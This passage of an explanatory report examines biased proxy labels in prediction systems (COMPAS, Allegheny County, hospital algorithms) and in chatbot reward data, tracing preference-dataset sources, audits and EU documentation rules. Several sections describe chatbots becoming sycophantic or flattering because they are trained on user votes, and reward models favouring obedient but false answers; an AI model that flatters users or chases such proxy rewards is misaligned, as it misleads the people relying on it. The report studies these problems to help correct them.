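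But calibration may not make the comparison fair, because common and rare outcomes are easier to predict than evenly split ones. A model with no information about individual students could assign each a 93% chance of being White and have an average log loss of 0.25. For first-year grades, its best option would be to predict 50% every time, for a loss of 0.69. Race was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students, which is also close to the share who are White.

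The first model is still a good reason for concern because the AUROC of 0.89 does not depend on how common each race is. The evidence against the second model is weaker. Its predictions correlated less with race (0.10) than with the permitted outcomes (0.14 to 0.21), so it may have failed mainly because most students are White. Comparing each loss with the loss from always guessing the average would reduce this problem.

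Coston's second example is COMPAS, the risk instrument from Broward County, with re-arrest as the permitted outcome. The test did not establish discriminant validity for race or for being under 25. Because there were two tests, the smaller p-value had to be at most 0.025, and the p-value for race was 0.0255. The result for age was far from the threshold, but being under 25 was less common than re-arrest, which again makes it easier to predict.

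Coston uses this example mainly to show the limits of the method. If COMPAS had passed, it would have predicted re-arrest better than race, but re-arrest could still have been a poor measure of crime. The data also left out defendants who stayed in jail and so had no opportunity to reoffend. When a model doesn't pass, Coston recommends getting more test data and then reconsidering what the model should predict. Builders who keep adjusting a model until it passes will eventually get a pass by chance.

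### Choosing or constructing a better label

The simplest correction is to train on a different record, as Epic did when it stopped using billing codes as its label for sepsis and Meta did when it trained a recommender on survey answers. If no better record exists, leaving out certain features can limit the damage, as described in the section on arrests.

Replacing a label helps only if the new label's errors are less harmful, which can be hard to judge. Allegheny County's original tool had a second score, which predicted whether someone would call again about a child if the agency did not investigate. County leaders never fully accepted it, and a review found that it was a poor guide to which calls needed investigation. At the end of 2014, Pennsylvania also expanded the list of people who must report suspected abuse, so old records of repeat calls no longer matched current reporting. Chouldechova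 and colleagues preferred to predict removal from home, partly because hotline staff do not decide on removals and so cannot directly make the predictions come true. But removal depends on other officials' judgement, and it has the selective labels problem described earlier.

Builders can also combine several records in a measurement model, which estimates the target outcome from whatever data they have. Suppose that clinics have recorded 120 people in a town as needing treatment for some illness, and a pharmacy's records point to 100. Sixty people appear in both. Assume that everyone on either list really needs treatment, and that being on one list doesn't make a person in need more likely to be on the other. The clinics found 60 of the pharmacy's 100 people, so they have probably found 60% of everyone in need. The total is then

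120 / 0.6 = 200

The second assumption is doubtful, because people often go to the pharmacy with a prescription from a clinic. If this raised the overlap from 60 to 80, the same calculation would give 150 and miss a quarter of the people in need. A more general method, latent class analysis, can allow for false entries if there are enough records, but its standard form still assumes that the records' errors are independent.

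Guerdan and colleagues describe another approach, which uses experts' past decisions as the label where experts consistently agree, and the recorded outcome everywhere else. This approach assumes that agreement is a sign of good judgement, so it fails if the experts share a prejudice.

A held-out test can't establish whether a measurement model is right, because nobody has recorded the target outcome. Researchers often use simulated data instead, where they set the true outcome themselves. Guerdan and colleagues warn that such simulations are often designed around the problem the method solves, which can make the method look more reliable than it would be in practice.

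### Correcting many clicks with a few bookings

Sometimes builders can measure the target outcome directly, but only for a few cases. A travel website, for example, has many records of clicks on hotels and far fewer of bookings. A model trained only on bookings would be noisy, while one trained on clicks would learn which hotels people like to look at. Builders often compromise by averaging the two models or by training one model on both datasets with extra weight on the bookings. Bastani (2018) proves in *Predicting with Proxies* that, in the worst case, neither method improves on the better of the two original models by more than a constant factor.

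Bastani's alternative has two stages. The first fits a linear model to the plentiful proxy labels, which gives each feature j a weight bⱼ. The second uses the few direct labels to find corrected weights βⱼ that minimise

average squared error on the direct labels + λ × Σ |βⱼ − bⱼ|

The second term penalises every change from the proxy model's weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Small changes don't improve the fit enough to offset the penalty, so the method leaves most weights exactly as they were and corrects only those that the direct labels strongly contradict.

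When the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the calculation is easy to do by hand. For each feature, the difference between the weight from the bookings and the weight from the clicks shrinks towards zero by λ/2. If it reaches zero, the feature keeps its weight from the clicks. The table uses invented weights and λ = 0.4, so each difference shrinks by 0.2.

| Feature | Weight from clicks | Weight from a few bookings | Difference | Corrected weight | True weight for bookings |
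|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −0.20 | −1.10 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| Star rating | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Guest reviews | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Location | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The errors in the weights total 0.80 for the clicks, 0.50 for the bookings and 0.10 for the corrected model. The method fixes the large error on price and makes no correction for three small differences that were only noise.

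This works because clicks and bookings differ in only one respect. Bastani's central assumption is that the bias is sparse, meaning it affects few features. If the three small differences in the table had been real, the method would have erased them, and the corrected weights would have had a total error of 0.50, compared with 0.10 for the bookings alone.

When the assumption holds and there are enough proxy labels, the method can greatly reduce the number of direct labels needed. Without it, the number needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the number of features. With it, the number grows with the square of the number of biased features, and only slowly with the total number of features. Bastani ran simulations with 100 features, 1,000 proxy labels and 150 direct labels. When the bias affected few features, the method did almost as well as a model that knew the bias in advance.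 When the bias affected all of them, it did only slightly better than training on both datasets with extra weight on the direct labels.

The assumption fits real hotel searches well. In data from the travel website Expedia, a high price discouraged bookings far more than clicks, while nearly all the other features had similar effects on both. Bastani then trained models on samples of 10,000 search results. The two-stage method closed about half the gap between the best standard method and a model trained on the bookings in more than 2 million results.

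In another test, Bastani predicted diabetes at one healthcare provider using 301 of its own patients and 980 from larger providers. The proxy was the same diagnosis in the larger providers' patients. The two-stage method again predicted best, and its results suggested that the providers kept records differently. For example, 5.6% of the larger providers' patients had a diagnosis of obesity, compared with 0.9% at the smaller one, although the two groups had similar recorded body mass index.

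Label bias between groups may be harder to correct this way. The hospital algorithm did not use race as a feature, so the effect of race on costs could be spread across many features that correlate with race. The direct labels must also be accurate and come from the kinds of people the system will score. A few hundred careful health assessments of patients who often see doctors would not correct the scores of patients who seldom do.

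### The case for not building the system

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that better labels would not be enough to fix "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict people's futures and basing decisions about those people on the predictions. One of their seven objections is that the label rarely matches what the institution cares about. They also object that accurate predictions don't always lead to good decisions, that individual lives are hard to predict, and that people have little chance to challenge the results. Each problem may have a partial remedy, but the remedies take time and money, and developers sell these systems as cheap and fast.

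In one hypothetical example, a state gives driving licences to teenagers according to their predicted risk of an accident. Accidents are rare, so the developers train the model to predict speeding violations instead, and the roads become much less safe than the developers had promised.

Wang and colleagues searched news reports, research papers and modelling competitions, found 47 possible examples of such systems, and studied eight of the most consequential, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's tool. They found at least partial evidence for all seven objections in each case. They conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. Institutions could use published rules instead, or hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

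More than half of the 56 findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, some of it from similar systems. Wang and colleagues also chose eight well-documented cases with serious consequences, so these cases don't show that every such system fails. They accept that low-stakes uses, such as choosing who sees travel advertisements, need much less justification, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm.

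The best defense of a score based on flawed records is that people also make decisions from flawed records. Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, hotline staff could look up a family's history, but reading all of it might take hours. Chouldechova and colleagues say that a father's recent criminal record might decide one case and go unnoticed in another. The agency chose not to investigate 52% of reports, and another call came in about 53% of the children in those reports within two years. The researchers also cite evidence that Black children were more likely than White children to be investigated even when their risk was lower. A score at least lets the agency apply the same threshold to every family.

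If the label is biased, a fixed threshold will be unfair in the same way every time. Staff also know things that the records leave out. Allegheny County's tool did not use what the caller had alleged, and supervisors overrode nearly one in four of the investigations it marked as mandatory. A useful evaluation would therefore compare decisions made with the score to decisions made without it, using a measure that depends on neither, such as later serious injuries. It seems reasonable to expect developers and agencies to provide this evidence, since they have the records and the families do not.

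### Which methods work for reward models?

The oracle test works for reward models without changes. If Meta's reward model had predicted hearts perfectly, it would still have favoured goodbyes. Outcome cross-validation also works, and Meta in effect used it when it also scored the models trained on hearts for helpfulness. But a reward model needs checking again after the language model has trained on it, because training changes the answers that the reward model has to score.

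Developers have also combined many proxy labels with a few direct ones. Askell and colleagues trained models on forum votes before direct labels, the same order as in Bastani's method, but without assuming that the two kinds of judgement differ in only a few respects. The models apparently had to unlearn part of the forum's ranking, which suggests that the differences were not small.

Measurement models can help with unreliable raters. Chew and colleagues describe Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which uses disagreements between annotators to estimate both the true labels and each person's reliability. *Users as Annotators* applies a similar idea to chatbot users. These methods can reduce the influence of careless users, but if most users prefer flattery, a model that learns from their agreement will treat flattery as correct.

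Sensitivity analysis is useful when few users give feedback. Suppose that only half of users vote, and 45% of those who do prefer an agreeable answer to a correction. According to the formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training on these votes would make the model less sycophantic. But if more than 55% of the users who don't vote prefer the agreeable answer, training on votes from all users would make it more sycophantic.

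Coston's test could be adapted to pairs of answers. The permitted outcome would be which answer experts prefer, and the impermissible one would be which answer is longer or agrees more with the user. If the answers appear in random order, the first is the longer one about half the time and the experts' choice about half the time, so neither outcome is easier to guess than the other. This avoids the difficulty with race in the law school data.

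Developers can also leave a doubtful signal out of the reward. They can train a chatbot without rewarding heart reactions, but a child welfare agency has to decide which calls to investigate whether or not it has a score.

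## What should be recorded about where reward data came from?

Developers can drop or correct a doubtful signal only if they know it is in their data. Public preference data often passes through several teams, each of which merges, filters or relabels what it received. A typical example ends up as a prompt, an answer marked "chosen" and an answer marked "rejected". A Reddit vote, a crowdworker's decision and a verdict from GPT-4 all look the same in this format. The format leaves out who judged, what they saw on the screen, why they were judging, and which answers nobody judged.

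Even simple filtering can change what the data seem to show. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) merges two public sets of Chatbot Arena votes and keeps only single-question conversations in which the voter picked a winner. This leaves 155,577 votes out of roughly 240,000, a total inferred from the names of the two sets.

Dropping ties makes preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose 1,000 voters compare an answer that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it. If 120 prefer the agreeing answer, 80 prefer the correction and 800 call it a tie, then 60% of the votes that aren't ties favour agreement. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives 52%. In the earlier example of how training amplifies sycophancy, a 60% preference could raise a model's agreement with mistakes from 20% to 65%. With the same amount of training, a 52% preference would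 raise it only to 27%.

### Tracing one mixture to its sources

In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a mixture of ten public datasets that other researchers have since reused. Their documentation is better than most, so readers can work out who judged what.

| Source | Who wrote the answers | Who judged them | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Language model | Crowdworkers | 115,396 |
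| SHP | Reddit users | Reddit voters | 93,301 |
| HelpSteer | Language model | Human annotators | 37,131 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Language models | Human experts | 26,874 |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | GPT-4 | 340,025 |
| UltraInteract | Language models | GPT-4 | 161,927 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | Language models | GPT-3.5 | 50,156 |
| Capybara, OpenOrca and Argilla-Math | Language models | GPT-4 | 24,155 |

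Language models judged about 68% of the 848,965 pairs, although the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reddit voters supplied 11%.

The label "human" also covers several different tasks. HelpSteer's annotators scored each answer on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, instead of choosing between two answers. Other people later turned the scores into preference pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate judgements of helpfulness and safety, which can favour different answers.

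Dong and colleagues kept a pair of Reddit comments only if one had more than twice the score of the other, and kept at most five pairs per post. This left about a quarter of SHP's 385,000 pairs. The score requirement removes close votes, but it may also favour comments that got early upvotes by luck, because a high score attracts more upvotes.

The preferred Reddit comments were about twice as long as the rejected ones, averaging 174 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 89. In some other sources, the preferred answers were shorter than the rejected ones. A reward model trained on the whole mixture had a correlation of only 0.06 between an answer's length and its score, compared with 0.19 for an earlier model. Dong and colleagues think the sources with shorter preferred answers may partly explain the improvement. But a low overall correlation could also hide opposite biases, such as favouring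 long answers about cooking and short ones about mathematics. This is much easier to check if every pair is still labelled with its source.

Some of the documentation disappeared when other researchers reused the mixture. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a version with eight sources instead of ten. Its text has a phrase about each source, but its table lists only each source's name and number of pairs, without the columns for who wrote and who judged the answers.

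### When a reward model disagrees with the label

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five public preference datasets by scoring both answers in every pair with the reward model FsfairX. In four of the datasets, the chosen answer got the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The share was higher in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, probably because its creators made the rejected answers by adding bugs to working code.

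The disagreements do not show which side is wrong. If the recorded label is right with probability a, the reward model is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, then

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Agreement of 75% between the labels and the reward model could mean that the labels are perfect and the reward model is right 75% of the time, or the reverse. It could also mean that each is right about 85% of the time, with independent errors. If they tend to make the same errors, both could be less accurate than that. For example, if both are right on 65% of pairs, both are wrong on 10%, and each is right on half of the rest, then each is right about 78% of the time.

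FsfairX likely shares errors with the data it was used to audit, although Djuhera and colleagues call it independent. It comes from the *RLHF Workflow* team, and its training data included UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets in the audit. TuluDPO, another of the five, also contains much of UltraFeedback. The researchers found a similar overall pattern when they compared FsfairX with a second reward model on two of the datasets, but public reward models often have common origins. Many disagreements between FsfairX and the dataset labels may also have no right answer. GPT-4 sometimes gave both UltraFeedback answers the same score, so the choice between them was arbitrary.

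Filtering HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, to keep only the pairs on which the label and FsfairX agreed raised one model's average benchmark score by 0.7 points and another's by 0.4. The benchmarks mostly covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so the result doesn't show whether the models became more or less sycophantic. If FsfairX favoured flattery, the filter would remove some pairs in which a person had preferred a correction.

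The audit also shows how hard it is to recover lost information. TuluDPO has 272,898 pairs from several earlier mixtures, with no record of where each pair came from or how it got its label. Djuhera and colleagues had language models read the pairs and annotate them for topic, difficulty and quality, but the text doesn't show whether the judge was a paid expert or a passing visitor.

### Who wrote the question?

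Preference datasets seldom record whether the judge also wrote the prompt, although this may affect the labels. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot used by both doctors and the general public. Doctors ask about obscure conditions and like detailed answers full of medical terms. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to favor technical answers to such questions regardless of who asks, because the person's background is a confounder that affects both the question and the preferred answer.

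Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of HH-RLHF in which every pair of responses had two labels, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Other researchers had generated some of these labels artificially. In the original data, people judging helpfulness mostly wrote ordinary requests, and people judging harmlessness wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model on data with this split, with the relevant goal given as an input. When they tested the models for helpfulness on the provocative prompts or harmlessness on the ordinary ones, accuracy fell to just below 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy improved when the training data included more of these mismatched cases.

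They found a similar problem with qualities that usually occur together. In UltraFeedback, truthful answers also tend to follow instructions well, with a correlation of 0.63. They created labels that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and following instructions three quarters, then trained reward models on samples with different correlations between the two.

| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
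|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changed, so an ordinary test would miss most of the damage. It would matter if the language model learned to write obedient but false answers.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts to judges at random where possible. Otherwise, they suggest asking users to explain their choices or collecting information about users' backgrounds and past use. In their main experiment, the reward models were given each judge's goal, which a company with ordinary chatbot ratings would have to guess.

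### Checking 40 million pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to repair public preference data on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 sources and kept 26 million. People checked a small share, and language models used those decisions as examples when checking others. Reward models trained on the checked data then helped filter the rest.

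Quantity alone did little. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced a model no better than one trained on the small starting set. Having language models check a sample without human examples raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. Human checking helped more, but the amount depended on what the checkers had to work with:

| What the human checkers had | Average score |
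|---|---|
| No additional checking | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on what a good answer needed | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, other tools and a strict procedure | 74.2 |

The same people did all three kinds of checking, on similar sets of pairs. A dataset card that says only "human-annotated" would not distinguish between them. The table also supports the earlier suggestion that commissioned labels have an advantage because developers can improve the instructions.

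Liu and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected answers in pairs they had discarded, then trained a model on them. This raised the average score of their best model from 85.8 to 88.6 on seven benchmarks. A swapped label may well be better for training a helpful chatbot, but it no longer records what the original judge chose. If Reddit voters preferred a joke to a useful answer, the original label accurately recorded the vote. Keeping both labels would let later researchers study the votes or undo the swap.

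### Datasheets and licence audits

The best-known proposal for documenting training data is *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first published in 2018. They compare it to the datasheets that come with electronic components. Dataset creators answer questions under seven headings: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The questions cover who collected the data, how much they earned, and whether the creators kept the raw data.

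A datasheet's motivation questions cover why someone created the dataset, which may not be why people made the records in it. SHP's creators wanted to train models on human preferences, while Reddit users vote to promote comments they like. A careful creator could explain the difference under "collection process" or under "uses", which includes a question about whether anything in the collection might affect future uses. But no question specifically covers what the people who made the records hoped to gain. A datasheet also describes a whole dataset, so it is of limited help once someone has mixed that dataset's pairs with others.

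The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traces datasets through such mixtures. In their 2023 audit of more than 1,800 text datasets, Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari and colleagues recorded each dataset's sources, creators, licence and features such as language and topic. They found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets and often gave the wrong one for the rest. This work helps developers find out where a dataset came from and whether they may use it. It covers much less about incentives or what judges saw, and a properly licensed dataset can still have badly biased labels.

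### What developers disclose

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents about six families of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. He looked for answers to ten questions, including who the annotators were, where the prompts came from and which data the developers threw away. He found detailed answers only for the GPT, Claude and Llama families, mostly in papers from 2022 and 2023. For example, OpenAI had published its full instructions to annotators, and Anthropic had released some of its preference data.

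By 2025, developers had stopped publishing much of this detail. The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 did not explain whether or how the companies had used human preference data. Chalkidis thinks this is mainly because developers now write more about new capabilities and rely more on data generated by models, but he does not rule out commercial secrecy.

The European Union now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the text used for training. This confirms that preference data was used, but the phrase could refer to expert comparisons, thumbs-up ratings, or both.

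*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes its preference dataset in more detail, giving its size (82,000 pairs) and naming the public sources. It also explains that the developers made some pairs by having a stronger model write a deliberately bad answer and a weaker model write a good one. The labels in these pairs come from the developers' instructions, which readers couldn't know without that explanation.

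The most informative accounts of user feedback have come from a Meta research paper, which described the company's use of heart reactions, and from OpenAI, which explained the role of thumbs ratings in the GPT-4o update only after it had withdrawn the model.

### What European law requires

The purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, how sensitive the data is, and the possible consequences for the people concerned. An organisation can skip this test if people consent to the new use or if certain laws permit it. Research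 and statistics count as compatible uses with suitable safeguards.

Purpose limitation protects people from unexpected uses of their data, and complying with it does not show whether a label is accurate. If a company tells users from the start that it will train on their ratings, training is one of the original purposes, but the ratings can still be biased towards flattery. The GDPR does not cover data that no longer relate to an identifiable person.

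Article 10 of the AI Act is much more relevant to this report. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their training, validation and test data properly, which includes considering where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. Providers must also consider how they labelled and cleaned the data, what they assume the data measure, and whether there are harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. These duties cover the main problems with using arrests to measure crime and the feedback loops that can follow.

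The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain systems in policing, education, employment and public benefits. For AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

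Even then, Article 10 will not cover most of the reward data described here, because ordinary chatbots, coding assistants and recommenders are generally not high-risk. For high-risk systems, the requirement to consider why data was originally collected applies only to personal data, so it would not usually cover a software test. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, but they don't have to publish all of it.

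### A record for thumbs-up ratings

A useful record could fit on a page. The example below is for an invented dataset of 400,000 ratings collected from a chatbot while it gave 50 million answers.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Why did the button exist? | To help the support team find bad answers. Training was a later idea. |
| Who judged? | Users who chose to press a button. They rated 0.8% of answers, and 5% of these users gave half of the ratings. |
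| What did they see? | One answer, with no alternative. A thumbs-down opened a form, so it took more effort than a thumbs-up. |
| Who wrote the prompts? | The same users who judged the answers. |
| What did they want? | Mostly unknown. In a small survey, some said they were thanking the chatbot. |
| What could they not know yet? | Whether advice would work or a factual claim was true. |
| Which answers had no chance of a rating? | All answers in voice mode, which had no buttons. |
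| Which models wrote the answers? | Two versions, released in March and May. |
| What has changed since? | The team removed 9,000 ratings that contained personal details. A language model reversed 12,000 others, and the original ratings are in a separate column. |
| What did users know about training? | The privacy notice mentioned it from April onwards. |
| Has anyone checked the ratings? | No one has compared them with expert judgements. |

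Each rating would also need its own record of the source, the type of judge, whether the judge wrote the prompt, the original label and any later changes. This record should stay with the rating when someone merges the dataset with another. A developer could then train a reward model with and without one source, or check whether longer answers win more often in one source than in another.

### Would a record have helped?

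In some of the cases described earlier, the builders already knew where their labels came from. The hospital algorithm's manufacturer chose to predict costs, and Epic knew its sepsis labels came from billing. They would have learned nothing new about the source by filling out a form, but doing so might have made them write down their assumption that costs or bills were a good measure of illness.

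Meta also knew that its labels were heart reactions. People often send a heart when they say goodbye, which would have been the useful fact to record, but someone would have had to look for this pattern before training. A team that fills in the form from memory will miss this kind of problem.

A record is more valuable to people who use data collected by strangers, as most users of public mixtures do. But it can't show how large a bias is. The entry about who wrote the prompts suggests that the ratings may favour agreement, but measuring the effect would require independent judgements of a random sample of answers. The 0.8% response rate is also only a sign of possible bias, because the other 99.2% of answers might have received similar ratings or very different ones.

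The last entry in the table may be the most useful. A team that reads it can pay experts to judge a few hundred of the answers before training on the ratings. Without the record, the team might assume that someone had already done so.
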